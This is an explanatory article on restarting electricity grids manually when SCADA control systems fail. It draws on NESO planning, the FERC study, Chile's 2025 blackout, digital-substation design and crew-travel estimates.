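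That speed matters because a restarting grid reconnects customers in blocks, each small enough for the available generators to supply. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a draft published for consultation, assumes that the first block is connected 2.5 hours after NESO confirms the emergency and that others follow every ten minutes on average. Up to 12 local restart plans can run at once. If switching were the only limit, each plan could connect 130 blocks in 24 hours at that pace, or 44 at one block every half hour. Starting two hours late at the ten-minute pace would mean only 12 fewer blocks, so here too a slower pace could do more harm than a longer delay.

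NESO's modelling suggests that a ten-minute interval in every region would shorten restoration by about 33 percent relative to existing capability, compared with 24 percent from reducing the number of blocks that fail to connect and 21 percent from adding a gigawatt of local restart generation in each region. According to NESO, the interval depends partly on whether switching is remote or manual, but also on the layout of the network and how quickly generators can raise their output, so the 33 percent cannot be attributed to remote switching alone.

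NESO cannot test the standard by blacking out the country, so it relies on this model, exercises and reports from companies. In the 2025 reports, owners of 60 of the 72 gigawatts of generation under NESO agreements confirmed that their plants would be able to withstand 72 hours without outside power by the deadline. NESO judged this sufficient. It was less confident in the model, and rated the risk that the model's assumptions might become outdated at four out of five for both likelihood and impact, the highest combined score on its list.

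One of those assumptions is that SCADA keeps working for at least 72 hours, so operators can still see and command the grid during that time. The 24-hour target falls within that period, and the five-day target runs two days past it. If SCADA failed at the outset, NESO would have to recalculate its estimates of both the 2.5-hour start and the ten-minute interval for crews working by hand.

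## Can a blacked-out grid be restarted without its control system?

NESO's restoration model assumes that SCADA survives a national blackout, but when Chile's whole grid collapsed on 25 February 2025, one of the country's largest transmission companies lost its SCADA in the same minute. Its crews began the restart from control panels at the substations and connected several power plants before SCADA came back. How much the loss of SCADA delayed the restart is still disputed, and the answer depends on which stage of the restart is considered.

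### From one generator to a whole grid

Most power stations can't start without electricity for their pumps, fans and fuel systems, which they normally take from the grid. A black start therefore begins at a plant that can start without the grid, such as a hydroelectric station whose batteries can open the water gates, or a gas turbine that a diesel engine can turn. This step doesn't need SCADA, because the plant's own staff do it. In the joint FERC and NERC study of 2017, one company said that if its control room couldn't reach the plant, staff there would start the generator anyway and wait, disconnected from the grid, for instructions.

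Meanwhile dispatchers have to find out what state the grid is in. SCADA normally shows them within seconds which breakers are open and whether any part of the network is still live. Without it, they telephone power plants and neighbouring grid companies, and send people to look. Some of the companies FERC staff interviewed had already chosen the substations to visit first: those beside large power stations, those where several of the highest-voltage lines meet, and those where islands would later join.

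The next task is to carry power from the self-starting plant to a larger one that needs it, along a route called a *cranking path*. Dispatchers first have the breakers along the path opened, so that the small generator does not accidentally take on a city's load, and then energise one section at a time. A long line with nothing connected to it behaves like a capacitor and raises the voltage at its far end, sometimes enough to damage equipment or trip the generator, so the voltage must be read after each breaker is closed and before the next one is. With SCADA, a dispatcher closes the breakers and reads the voltages from a desk. Without it, a qualified worker at each substation closes the breaker on a spoken instruction and reads the voltage back. Some companies would send relay technicians, who can get detailed readings from the digital relays. Substation meters generally show amperes while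 control room staff work in megawatts, so operators keep conversion tables.

Once the larger plant is running, it needs customers, since most generators run poorly with almost no load. Dispatchers have to add them in small blocks. How small follows from the physics of rotating machines. When a block of load connects, the generators supply it at first by slowing down, and the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

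initial fall in frequency (hertz per second) = f × P / (2 × H × S)

where f is the normal frequency, P the size of the block in megawatts, S the rating of the running generators in megavolt-amperes, and H their inertia constant, the number of seconds for which their stored motion could supply full output. Take a 50-hertz island with 200 megavolt-amperes of generators and an H of four seconds. A 10-megawatt block makes the frequency fall at about 0.3 hertz per second, which the governors can normally catch. A 50-megawatt block makes it fall at nearly 1.6 hertz per second. Chile's grid code lets generators disconnect below 47.5 hertz, and at that rate the island would get there in 1.6 seconds if the governors did nothing.

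Nobody can correct that over the telephone. The dispatcher has to choose a block of load that the governors can handle, which is hard because a neighbourhood that has been dark for hours draws more power than usual when it comes back. Every refrigerator and heater starts at once, an effect known as *cold load pickup*. SCADA would show the load on each feeder before the blackout, the current output of each generator, and the frequency after each step. Without it, the dispatcher, the substation crew and the plant operator have to talk through every block. Most of the eight companies had a spreadsheet to calculate how much reserve was left for the next block. They expected this stage to be among the most labour-intensive.

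Several restarts usually run in parallel, and each grows into an island with one generator holding its frequency. To join two islands, a worker has to close a breaker between them when the frequency, the voltage and the position in the cycle match on both sides. A bad match can wrench generator shafts. Whether or not SCADA works, all eight companies leave this to specialists, such as protection staff, who use instruments at substations chosen in advance.

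SCADA becomes more important as the grid is restored. The state estimator and contingency analysis have almost nothing to analyse while the network is dead, so losing them early does little harm. When operators merge islands and reconnect to neighbouring grids, they need to know what the next failure would do, and a model that engineers update by hand from telephoned readings cannot keep up. One company hoped to refresh such a model every several hours. Some said they might deliberately keep their islands apart for longer if SCADA was still out, or if nobody knew whether an attacker was still in it, so that another collapse would black out less of the grid. Each island must hold its own reserve, though, which leaves less generation to serve customers.

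### What eight companies said they could do

All eight companies believed they could restart without SCADA, only more slowly, but none told FERC staff how much longer it would take. They estimated that a restart after a widespread blackout might take more than a day even with everything working.

Much of the extra work falls on field staff. To make the best use of the most qualified, some companies would send a switching crew elsewhere as soon as it had finished and leave behind someone who could read meters. One company had sorted its substations into three groups: bases staffed around the clock, sites that crews from those bases would inspect on fixed routes, and sites that crews would visit only if there was a reason.

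The companies would also call extra dispatchers into the control room, along with scribes to keep the log and engineers to run studies offline. All of them used paper diagrams in some form. Some assign "pinners", who mark up a printed diagram of the grid or push coloured pins into it to show which breakers are closed and which lines are live. Another company had a paper map of its whole transmission system with coloured magnets. One had a "communicator" to sort the readings arriving by voice before they reached the operators. The extra people are needed because a SCADA screen updates thousands of values automatically, while in a manual restart someone has to report each value by telephone and someone else has to write it down in the right place.

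A restart that takes more than a day would also outlast the companies' substation batteries, which were typically designed to last at least eight hours. Crews can make the batteries last longer by switching off whatever the building does not need. Some companies had permanent generators at every substation on their restart routes, while others would have to bring portable ones. The generators also need fuel, and one company warned that a priority contract with a fuel supplier is of little use if the depot's pumps have no power or the delivery trucks are parked behind electric garage doors.

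Most of the companies planned on 12-hour shifts, extending to 16 hours in an emergency. Twelve-hour shifts need two people per post per day, about half the staff that a 40-hour week would require, but few crews could keep them up for weeks. Substations often have a cot or two but generally lack food, water or toilets fit for a long stay. The companies planned to rely on hotels and the arrangements they use after storms, but FERC's staff pointed out that the hotels might also have no power.

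These are stated capabilities, and FERC's staff didn't time any restarts. One of the eight companies did not use SCADA for its restoration steps, so losing it would change less for that company. But by 2016, only a few of the companies had ever included a loss of SCADA in their restoration drills. Those few found small things to fix that people discover only by practicing, including the need for security escorts for field crews, refresher training for people who do not normally read substation meters, and better forms for recording the readings.

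### Chile, 25 February 2025

Chile's blackout began with maintenance on a communications link. According to the official fault study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), the protective relays on a double 500-kilovolt line tripped both circuits during an attempt to restore a lost data channel between the relays. The line, which was carrying about 1,800 megawatts south, had no fault. The grid split in two. The southern part collapsed in about five seconds and the northern part after about four minutes, cutting off all 11,066 megawatts of the country's demand.

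Chile was well prepared on paper to restart its grid after the February 2025 blackout, but Transelec, the company in charge of nine of the 17 restoration areas, had just lost its SCADA. *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025) lists a company in charge of each area and about 4,200 megawatts of black-start capacity across all 17, more than a third of the lost load. Velar manages electrical studies at the National Electricity Coordinator, which runs the Chilean grid.

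Transelec (2025) explained the SCADA failure in a letter to the coordinator a week later. Its main control centre, in a building at the Cerro Navia substation in Santiago, had a battery-backed supply and a standby generator. The batteries failed to keep the SCADA system running, and a fault in the generator's automatic controls stopped it from starting. Staff began starting the generator by hand at 15:20, four minutes into the blackout, and restored part of the building's power. They also turned to the backup control centre at another substation, Alto Jahuel, but a problem with the command sequence prevented the SCADA software there from restarting, and Transelec had to call the manufacturer in the United States. SCADA was available and connected to the coordinator again at 17:39, two hours and 23 minutes after the blackout began.

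The direct telephone lines to the coordinator failed when the building lost power. They worked intermittently after the generator started and fully from 17:55. Transelec's staff used mobile and satellite phones in the meantime, and the company maintained that it was never out of contact.

Every type of backup that the American companies had described to FERC's staff was in place: backup power, a second control centre, alternative telephones and crews who could work locally. The telephones and the crews worked. The batteries, the generator's automatic start and the backup SCADA failed within the same few minutes because the blackout made all of them necessary at once, a problem that an inventory of backups would not have revealed.

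### Did the missing SCADA delay the recovery?

The coordinator has consistently said that control-system failures slowed the restart. Primicias' *Estas fueron las causas del apagón masivo en Chile* reports that its president told a press conference the day after the blackout that failures of remote control and of the computer system used to operate the lines had delayed recovery. In the fault study, as summarised by the law firm JDF, the coordinator named the lack of SCADA visibility and communications problems as the main causes of delay, because it could not see the measurements it needed to direct the recovery. Velar adds that several companies in charge of restoration areas had SCADA failures, which hid the state of both the black-start plants and the transmission equipment.

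Transelec denied that its outage was to blame. It argued that its staff were already at substations around the country, and that while SCADA was down they had operated equipment locally and allowed several power plants to connect. It also pointed out that full recovery came many hours after its SCADA was back.

That last argument is weak. A restart is a sequence, so a delay near the beginning pushes back everything after it, and a long recovery doesn't show that the start was prompt. The point about the crews is better, but it shows only that local operation was possible, not that it was as fast. Transelec itself said its crews could operate the equipment *if they received the necessary instructions*. That condition was part of the difficulty, because the coordinator needed to see the grid to work out what the instructions should be.

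The times put a rough limit on the delay caused directly by the loss of Transelec's SCADA. Velar reports that 90 percent of regulated demand, mostly homes and small businesses, was back within nine hours. If nothing useful had happened while the SCADA was down, the direct delay would be two hours and 23 minutes, a little over a quarter of the nine hours. At the load before the blackout, that is about 26 gigawatt-hours of unserved demand. The actual direct delay must have been shorter, since some plants did connect in that time. Indirect delay is harder to bound, because batteries drain while crews wait and some steam plants need many more hours to restart if they miss the chance to do so while hot. Any delay from SCADA failures at other companies would add to the total, but Velar's figures don't include how long those failures lasted.

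Several black-start plants also failed to synchronise with the grid, which Velar lists as a separate cause of delay. According to La Batalla, a Chilean minister named Rapel and Ventanas among the plants that did not come back in time, and compared the recovery, which took 18 hours or more, with a 2011 blackout that was over in three. The comparison makes the 2011 recovery look somewhat better than it was, because the north of Chile then had a separate grid. Still, even with a fully working control system, dispatchers cannot restart a grid from generators that will not connect. The dispute depends on whether some of those plants would have synchronised sooner if control-room staff had been able to see them, and neither side's account settles that.

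Sources disagree even on how long Chile's recovery took. Velar reports that all demand was restored within 24 hours. The consultancy Systep's *Reporte Sector Electrico* (2026) says about 80 percent of supply was back after 14 hours and all of it after 34. The IEA says about half the country was reconnected that night and the system was back to normal at around nine the next morning, some 18 hours after the collapse. Velar's figure of 90 percent after nine hours leaves out large industrial users, so it and Systep's 14-hour figure can both be right if those users came back later than households. The three times for full recovery probably differ because the sources define a return to normal differently. Anyone citing Chile as a measured example of manual restoration should say which figure they are using.

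### The audit, the universities and the fines

The coordinator hired the American consultancy Quanta Technology to examine Transelec's systems, and later released a public version of the final audit of its SCADA and telecommunications, as Global Transmission reported. The auditors concluded that the required tests would have revealed the potential weaknesses in the control building's power supply if Transelec had carried them out. La Tercera's *Apagón 25F* quotes this finding and reports in its headline that the auditors also described a "vague and deficient" understanding of the problems. Transelec replaced the battery banks two days after the blackout and corrected the generator's controller. If the batteries could be replaced in two days, finding the fault beforehand would have cost little compared with the blackout, which the IEA estimates cost about 450 million dollars.

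A team from Chilean universities found in simulations that the blackout could have been avoided if all generators had complied with the grid code and the automatic schemes that disconnect load at low frequency had worked. Velar shows that in the coordinator's similar simulation, the centre-south island, with 70 percent of demand, should have kept running. Crews would then have been reconnecting the rest of the country to a live grid, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015, and the state of Transelec's batteries might never have come to light.

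The regulator (SEC in its Spanish initials) brought charges against the coordinator and eight companies in August 2025. It first fined Transelec, InterChile (which owns the line that tripped), Alfa Transmisora and members of the coordinator's board, according to CNN Chile's *SEC posterga hasta julio alza en cuentas de luz*. A week later it fined CGE Transmisión and Engie about 4.2 billion pesos each for failing to maintain the backup facilities of their SCADA systems, bringing the total past 29 billion pesos, as TVR's *corte de luz* reports. Transelec was in charge of nine of the 17 restoration areas and Engie of four. Transelec's SCADA backup had failed that day, and the regulator judged that Engie had not properly maintained its own. The regulator also confirmed smaller fines on Engie and Generadora Metropolitana for their part in the blackout, according to Morel in *SEC multa a dos empresas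 de energía*.

In November 2026 the Santiago Court of Appeals annulled the fines on five board members, with one judge dissenting. 24 Horas' *Apagón del 25F* (2026) explains that the regulator had accused them of letting the line carry 1,800 megawatts when the reference value was 1,600, and that the court found no specific negligent act linking any of them to the blackout. The ruling was about how the blackout started, and did not address the finding on SCADA backup or how the missing SCADA affected the recovery.

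### Spain and Portugal two months later

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was also a sudden, total collapse with little physical damage, in this case after a voltage surge. The IEA calls the restoration rapid and does not mention any loss of SCADA in its account.

Chile lost much of its SCADA and had 90 percent of household demand back in nine hours, while Spain and Portugal, with no reported loss, took 12 to 16 hours to finish restoring supply. These times can't isolate the effect of SCADA, because the Chilean figure covers only households and the Iberian one covers the whole restoration. The grids also faced different conditions. Spain and Portugal had a considerably larger load to reconnect, but Spain could energise its first lines from the live grids of France and Morocco, which let it skip the most delicate part of a black start along those borders. Chile had to rely on its own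 plants. Even so, the two cases make it hard to believe that losing SCADA for two or three hours turns a restoration of hours into one of weeks.

### Restarting when the controls may be lying

When Transelec's screens went dark, everyone knew it, and the readings could be trusted once the screens came back. After an attack, operators may still have SCADA but be unable to trust it, and a dispatcher who energises a line because of a false voltage reading could do real damage.

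DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, addressed this case in a programme called RADICS (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems), which ended in 2020. It aimed to let power companies restart within seven days of a cyberattack that they could not recover from on their own. Its researchers worked on sensors that measure the state of the grid independently of SCADA, an emergency communications network separate from the companies' own, and tools for finding malicious code in control devices. DARPA tested them on a small grid with real substation equipment on Plum Island, off Long Island, New York. In an exercise there in November 2018, utility crews and researchers tried to build a cranking path across the island while a team playing the attackers kept disrupting their work.

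These exercises come closer to a trial than anything in the FERC interviews, because people had to move real power through equipment that an attacker might have compromised. But the seven-day target was only an ambition for a hard case, set by people who thought recovery might otherwise take longer, and a small island grid cannot show how the work would scale to hundreds of substations. Beyond the tasks in the Chilean case, RADICS crews had to establish which readings were true before they could use them. A report from someone standing at the meter is one of the few sources that an attacker on the network cannot easily alter.

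### Starting from wind, batteries and small generators

All of the above assumes that there are large plants to start from. When Chile's grid collapsed, wind and solar were supplying 72 percent of its generation, according to Velar, and the solar and wind plants in the north mainly used *grid-following* inverters. These inverters convert a plant's output to alternating current by matching the frequency of a grid that is already running, so they have nothing to match on a dead grid. A *grid-forming* inverter sets the frequency itself and can in principle begin a black start, usually from a battery. The coordinator has since proposed new rules for both types.

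Britain's national system operator ran the Distributed ReStart project with the network company SP Energy Networks and the consultancy TNEI to investigate whether a restart could begin on the local networks where much of the new generation connects. The plan was to start one "anchor" generator, such as a biomass or hydro plant, use it to energise the surrounding local network, bring in nearby wind farms and batteries, and then extend supply to the transmission grid. The partners tried parts of the plan on live networks in Scotland, including with a grid-forming battery at Redhouse in Fife.

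A small island is harder to restart because its frequency falls faster when customers are reconnected. On the 200-megavolt-ampere island from the earlier example, connecting a 4-megawatt block of customers makes the frequency begin to fall at 0.125 hertz per second. On a local island with a single 20-megavolt-ampere generator and an inertia constant of three seconds, the same block makes it fall at about 1.7 hertz per second, more than 13 times as fast. At that rate, the frequency would pass 47.5 hertz in a second and a half. Operators cannot always connect smaller blocks, since the local network may not have the switches to divide them. The load also keeps changing, because wind output varies from minute to minute and rooftop solar panels on a reconnected street switch back on automatically some minutes later, with no notice to operators.

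A battery can make up the difference if it receives a signal within a fraction of a second. The project's engineers therefore designed an automatic controller for each local restoration zone, which would monitor the frequency, use the battery or a controllable load as each block connected, and coordinate the small generators. They were also concerned that local network control rooms have little experience of balancing an island, and that in a national blackout the same few engineers might have to run several islands at once.

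To restart a grid, a hydro station feeding a cranking path needs a working governor and people with telephones. An island of batteries, wind and one small generator would also need a fast controller with its own communications, and operators could not do the controller's job by hand if it failed. Engineers could limit this risk by keeping the controller local, so that it would work with the national SCADA down, and by keeping some conventional black-start plants as an alternative. A local controller would still not make a manual restart possible, and grid companies that retire their last large self-starting plants will have to decide whether they still want that option.

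## What can still be switched by hand in a digital substation?

To restart a system manually, crews must be able to operate its breakers on site, as they could with Ukraine's Soviet-era controls in 2015. In many newer substations, fibre-optic cable has replaced most of the copper wiring between the control building and the yard, and some of the switches that worked without a computer have been removed along with the copper.

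Engineers usually build *digital substations* to IEC 61850, a communication standard first published in 2003, according to *Substation Bill of Materials* (2025). Each has one or two internal networks. The *station bus* links the screens, controllers and relays inside the building. The *process bus*, if there is one, carries measurements and commands between the building and the equipment in the yard. Many utilities install only the station bus and keep copper wires to the breakers. T&D World's *National Grid Advances Digital Substations* reports that National Grid, which runs networks in Britain and the United States, decided to digitise the link to the breakers too.

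### Closing a breaker through copper and through a network

In a conventional substation, measurement wires run from the yard to relay panels in the control building, and wires for trip and close commands run back out (Byerly, Thakur and colleagues, *Distribution Digital Substation*, 2023). To close a breaker, a worker turns a switch on the panel, which connects the station battery to the wire leading to that breaker. The current typically passes through several contacts in series. One opens if an earth switch is closed, another closes only when the voltages on both sides of the breaker match, and a third stays open if a relay has locked the breaker out after a fault. If all of them are closed, the current reaches the closing coil, releasing a latch so that a charged spring drives the breaker's contacts together.

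In a fully digital substation, the worker selects the breaker on the station screen and confirms the command. The station computer sends a message over the station bus to the *bay controller*, a small computer that controls one breaker and the switches around it. The controller checks that the command comes from a permitted place, that no interlock blocks it and that the voltages match. It then sends a message over the process bus to a unit in a cabinet near the breaker. That unit closes a contact, and battery current flows through a short copper wire to the closing coil. In the outdoor designs that Hartmann's *The Copper Diet* describes for the manufacturer GE, this wire is 20 to 50 feet long.

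A digital substation has the same coil, spring and breaker as a conventional one, but it lacks the long wire that let someone in the building reach the coil without a computer. Where the owner has installed only a station bus, copper wires still connect the bay controller to the breaker, so a command from the controller's front panel doesn't need the yard network.

### The fallbacks, in order

If the station screen fails, workers can switch equipment from control points progressively closer to it. Each closer point relies on less technology but has fewer automatic checks. The table assumes a substation with both networks.

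| Where the worker gives the command | What must still work | Checks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Station screen | Station computer, both networks, bay controller, yard unit, battery, charged spring | Interlocks and voltage matching |
| Front panel of the bay controller | Bay controller, process bus, yard unit, battery, charged spring | The same, as long as the controller has data from neighbouring bays |
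| Buttons wired directly to the breaker's coils | Battery, charged spring, enough gas in the breaker | The breaker's own lockouts |
| Mechanical release on the breaker, if it has one | Charged spring, enough gas | Mostly the worker's own |
| Hand crank on a disconnector | The crank mechanism and a way to release its interlock | Mechanical locks and keys |

Guidelines in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Substation Automation System Based on IS/IEC 61850* (2024) require that workers can control each bay from its own equipment at all times, and that a fault in one bay controller does not affect the others. They also require a spare station computer that takes over within 30 seconds if the main one fails.

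A bay controller can also restrict where breaker commands may come from. Corna and Oliveira (2025), in *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems*, set a controller to accept only commands from its own bay. It carried out commands from its front panel and from an automatic controller in the bay, and blocked those from the station screen and SCADA. A key switch at the breaker can block network commands from every level. After an attack, crews could use that key to stop anyone reopening a breaker remotely, but they would first have to trust the controller, because its software does the blocking.

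Corna and Oliveira note that these settings never block manual commands at the breaker. Whether that includes a push button depends on the wiring. Rodriguez del Castillo, in *Clarifications on the local/remote concept 8/8*, raised the question with the standard's users' group. The group proposed that "manual control" means a mechanical action that works whatever state the controller is in. A button wired to the controller does not meet that definition, and the manufacturer may let the owner enable or disable it. Two buttons that look the same can therefore behave differently when the controller is dead, so crews need to find out beforehand which kind they have.

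To operate a circuit breaker by hand, workers mainly need energy stored in its mechanism. National Grid's *Circuit-Breakers* (2018), a specification for equipment connected to the transmission system in England and Wales, requires the operating mechanism to have open and close controls, a selector for local or remote control, and clear indicators of the breaker's position and the state of any spring. The mechanism must be able to open the breaker, close and reopen it 0.3 seconds later, and close and reopen it again after three minutes. A motor normally recharges the spring between operations. Without power for the motor, workers can operate the breaker only a few times before they must wind the spring by hand, if the design allows it.

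Under the same specification, a breaker must not be able to close unless it would have enough energy to open again. Breakers at the two highest voltages have two opening coils on separate batteries, and if both coils lose their supply, remote closing must be disabled too. The breaker also locks when the gas that extinguishes the arc between its contacts falls to a minimum density. Crews who arrive after the batteries have drained may therefore be unable to close an undamaged breaker electrically, even from its own cabinet.

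Disconnectors isolate equipment once a breaker has cut the current, and most motor-driven ones also accept a hand crank. They generally cannot interrupt a load, so opening one under load draws a long arc. To prevent this, a bolt often blocks the crank until a key or an electromagnet releases it. If the electromagnet depends on the bay controller or the battery, the worker needs an authorised way to override it when that equipment fails.

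### Enclosed equipment and the danger of standing close

Gas-insulated switchgear is harder to work on because its live parts are inside metal enclosures filled with pressurised gas. Workers usually cannot see the contacts, and cannot reach them with an insulated pole as they sometimes can in an open yard. They have to use the drive mechanism on the outside and rely on its position indicator. They also need to know the gas density, because switching when it is too low can cause a fault inside the enclosure. Under the Indian guidelines, the bay controller monitors each gas compartment, so if it fails, someone has to read the gauges on the equipment.

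People working at the device also risk an arc flash, a burst of heat and molten metal released when current jumps through the air. The danger is greatest when a worker closes a breaker onto a fault or opens a disconnector under load, and both mistakes are more likely without a working control system. Protective clothing and rules that keep people out of the room while equipment operates reduce the risk but slow the work. Some utilities use a portable remote actuator to switch equipment from a distance, but it needs its own power supply. A breaker may have a manual release that safety rules forbid crews to use while the breaker is connected to a live circuit.

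### What the standard removes and what owners remove

IEC 61850 lets a utility keep its manual controls. It replaces individual wires with standard messages, and the owner decides which wires and switches to keep alongside them. The Indian guidelines make even the process bus optional, and they require on and off buttons that can operate a breaker while its bay controller is out of service.

In its specification for 33 substations, Dubai's electricity company aimed to avoid conventional control and metering panels, as well as hardwired connections for inputs and outputs (Al Obaidli, Subramaniam and colleagues, *IEC 61850 Beyond Compliance*, 2017). Workers there use the station screen and the displays on individual devices, so crews have no panel meters for the readings they would telephone in during a manual restart. A slide in National Grid's *CIGRE GOTF IEC 61850* (2021), from a tour of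 its American laboratory, describes the station screen as something that "digitally replaces physical controls".

Hartmann shows a compromise for older sites where the copper wires already exist. The process bus carries the normal traffic, but workers can still trip or close each breaker with hardwired switches in the control building. If the yard unit loses power or communications, the breaker stays in its last position. In Hartmann's diagrams, the manual switches are outside the lockout function, so a worker must first check that no relay has locked the breaker out because of a fault.

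Some utilities still buy conventional panels. Electricity North West's *Specification for Protection and Control Relay Panels* (2023) has a clause on breaker control switches, and Price's *Protection, Alarm and Control Panels Associated with 36kV and 72kV Outdoor Switchgear* (2025) sets requirements for panels on National Grid's British distribution network. But a modern panel can hold digital relays, so its presence does not guarantee a hardwired switch.

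None of these documents gives the number of substations of each design, so the share that have kept a hardwired backup is unknown. Fully digital substations are probably a small minority. *RTE's R#SPACE*, published by the trade site Digital Substation, describes most projects as single-site trials, although RTE, the French transmission company, plans to extend its own design across a grid of 2,600 substations. If other large companies do the same, the designs they specify now will determine for decades what crews can operate by hand.

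### Closing a breaker without the checks

On a conventional panel, hardwired interlocks keep working when the station computer fails. In a digital substation, most interlocks are rules in the bay controllers' software, which need position data from switches in other bays. The Indian guidelines require suppliers to describe what happens when a neighbouring controller is off. They specify additional hardwired interlocks only for earth switches on the busbars and, where there is one, the transfer bus. The emergency buttons bypass every interlock. A worker can still close the breaker but might connect a live busbar to a line that a repair crew has earthed, causing a short circuit and endangering the crew.

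The synchronism check, which compares the voltages on the two sides of a breaker, also runs in the bay controller or protective relay. If both sides have a voltage of V but differ in phase by an angle δ, the voltage across the open breaker is

voltage difference = 2 × V × sin(δ / 2)

The voltage across the open breaker is about 17 percent of V at a phase difference of 10 degrees, equal to V at 60 degrees, and twice V at 180 degrees. If the frequencies of two islands differ by 0.1 hertz, their phase difference goes through a full 360 degrees every ten seconds, and they are within 10 degrees of each other for only about half a second of each cycle. Someone who closed the breaker at a random moment would have a one in 18 chance of doing so while the islands were that close.

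Most closures early in a black start connect a live section to a dead one, so there are no two voltages to match. The worker needs to confirm that the line is dead and not earthed. The missing check on whether two voltages match matters most where islands join, and the specialists sent there need a voltage their instruments can measure. Andersland, Fines and colleagues (2024) explain in *Experiences and recommendations from the ECoDiS project*, a report on Norwegian pilots, that newer low-power sensors eliminate the conventional current and voltage circuits. A specialist with a portable instrument may have nowhere to connect it unless the owner has kept a conventional voltage transformer at that point.

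### Finding faults and restoring settings

Digital substations also have features that could shorten a recovery. In Dubai's design, devices send messages even when nothing has changed, and each receiver raises an alarm if one fails to arrive. The specification allows no lost messages in a year on a link that sends one every second, which is about 31.5 million messages. A broken copper wire, by contrast, can go unnoticed until someone needs it, unless the owner has fitted a supervision circuit, as National Grid requires for the coils that open breakers. Some relays can also switch to measurements from another yard unit when one fails.

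Stored configurations are another advantage. IEC 61850 defines a common file format for a substation's configuration, so engineers can load a saved file into a replacement device instead of working out its settings again. Ruined hardware, such as the RTU that attackers damaged in Ukraine, still has to be replaced, but the file makes a compatible spare much quicker to set up. The file has to be current, and crews need a copy that an attacker could not have altered.

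Fewer wires also mean fewer connections to get wrong, and engineers can test more of the system in a factory. Andersland and colleagues expect installation to take about 20 percent less time, and replacing a control system to require about one week of disconnection instead of four. Endeavour Energy's *Substations go digital* reports that the Australian company built its first major digital substation in 15 months instead of the usual three years, and expects faster troubleshooting. These figures are for planned construction, when engineers have working tools and time to prepare.

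Experience with finding faults is less encouraging so far. Andersland and colleagues found that it still takes a long time, though they expect it to improve with practice. In Dubai, duplicate networks kept messages flowing after a first failure but could also hide that failure, so the designers added another method to detect it. Fingrid's *110kV Pernoonkoski Digital Substation Final Report* (2024), on a pilot by Finland's transmission company, describes five interconnected kinds of redundancy that made the system very difficult to handle without special knowledge. During factory testing, one test set began sending messages that were not marked as tests, and these overwrote the real equipment readings. A software update fixed the problem, but during a blackout it could have misled a crew about which breakers were closed.

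These specifications and pilot reports do not compare how long recovery takes in conventional and digital substations. Fingrid's pilot would have suited such a comparison because the digital system ran alongside a renewed conventional system on the same two line bays, and engineers could disconnect the digital system's commands from the live equipment. A trial could time how long crews take to complete the same switching task safely on each system, first with the station screen off and then with the bay controllers off as well.

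## How much do unstaffed sites and travel slow a manual recovery?

A hardwired breaker switch has to be operated by someone on site, and most substations, pumping stations and wind farms are unstaffed. Before manual work can start, a worker has to find out they are needed, collect the keys and tools, and drive there.

Remote control made it possible to leave these sites empty. Large substations once had shift operators who read the meters, kept a log and switched equipment when a dispatcher telephoned. Once RTUs could send the readings and carry out the commands, power companies could limit visits to inspections and repairs. Water companies did much the same at pumping stations, where a PLC runs the pumps and raises an alarm if something goes wrong. Most wind and solar farms were built after this change and never had an operator on site.

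In Poland, a wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a grid connection substation, which raises the voltage and lets the local distribution company monitor and control the connection. These substations typically have no staff, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* adds that small energy sites are numerous and widely scattered, have tight budgets, and depend on remote connections for operation and maintenance.

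Energa-Operator distributes electricity across a quarter of Poland, with one SCADA system, 319 high-voltage substations and 65,565 smaller ones. Its distribution business employs about 5,500 people, or one for every 12 substations. That count includes office staff, so there are more than 12 substations for each field worker. Most of the smaller substations are simple transformer stations that never had staff. The 319 large ones matter more in a recovery, and there are seven or eight for each of the company's 43 network service departments. If the large substations were evenly spread over the company's 75,000 square kilometres, they would be about 15 kilometres apart, a short drive when only one has a fault.

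### A simple estimate

Delays grow when many sites need a visit at once. Suppose that all crews set out together, and that each one drives to a site, does the work and goes on to the next. Then:

recovery time = visit rounds × (travel time + work time)

The number of rounds of visits is the number of sites divided by the number of crews, rounded up. If each of 30 sites requires 45 minutes of travel and 30 minutes of work, each visit takes an hour and a quarter. Thirty sites spread evenly over Energa-Operator's territory would be about 50 kilometres apart, so the 45-minute travel time assumes fairly clear roads.

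| Crews | Visit rounds | Last site finished after | Average site finished after | Sites finished within 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 12.5 hours | 6.9 hours | 18 |
| 5 | 6 | 7.5 hours | 4.4 hours | 30 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.75 hours | 2.5 hours | 30 |
| 30 | 1 | 1.25 hours | 1.25 hours | 30 |

If a qualified person were already at every site, the work would take half an hour. Three travelling crews need 12.5 hours, 25 times as long. They spend 7.5 of those hours travelling and the other five doing work that staff at all 30 sites could have done simultaneously. Faster vehicles would reduce only the travel time, and most sites would still have to wait for a crew to become free.

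The eight-hour column matters in a blackout because site batteries may last only about eight hours, the typical minimum at the American companies in the FERC study. Three crews can finish 18 sites in that time. At the other 12, the radio and the panel may have no power by the time a crew arrives, and the crew may need a portable generator. If that adds half an hour to each of these visits, the whole recovery takes 14.5 hours instead of 12.5. Five crews would avoid the delay because they can finish every site in 7.5 hours.

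If each of the 17 Ukrainian dispatch centres had sent out one crew in 2015, each crew would have had about three of the 50 or so substations to visit. At the speeds assumed here, that would have taken about 3.75 hours, which is within the range of the actual recovery times. The companies did not publish their crew numbers, so the match may be a coincidence.

### What the estimate leaves out

The formula gives all sites equal priority. If ten of the 30 supply most of the load, three crews who visit those first will finish them in five hours. If the crews visit sites in a poor order, finishing those ten could take 12.5 hours. In a black start, crews have less choice over the order because they have to switch the substations along a cranking path in sequence.

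Travel is likely to take longer in a blackout. Most of the companies that FERC staff interviewed expected heavy traffic to delay their field workers, and one had arranged for helicopters in case the roads became impassable. All of them assign people who live near their substations. One company's crews always carry the restoration procedures in their vehicles, and others keep current paper diagrams at the sites, which can save a detour to the depot. If travel time doubled to 90 minutes, ten crews would need six hours and three crews would need 20 hours.

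A company also has to contact its crews. Some of the companies had lists of who should go where, but others found such lists hard to keep current because of holidays and illness, and preferred to train several people for each job. Most relied on outside vendors for the mass-alert systems that call people in. Shift limits also restrict how many sites each crew can visit. A crew eight hours into a 12-hour shift has time for three more visits, or six if the company extends the shift to its emergency limit of 16 hours. Three such crews could finish nine of the 30 sites, or 18 with the extension, before needing relief.

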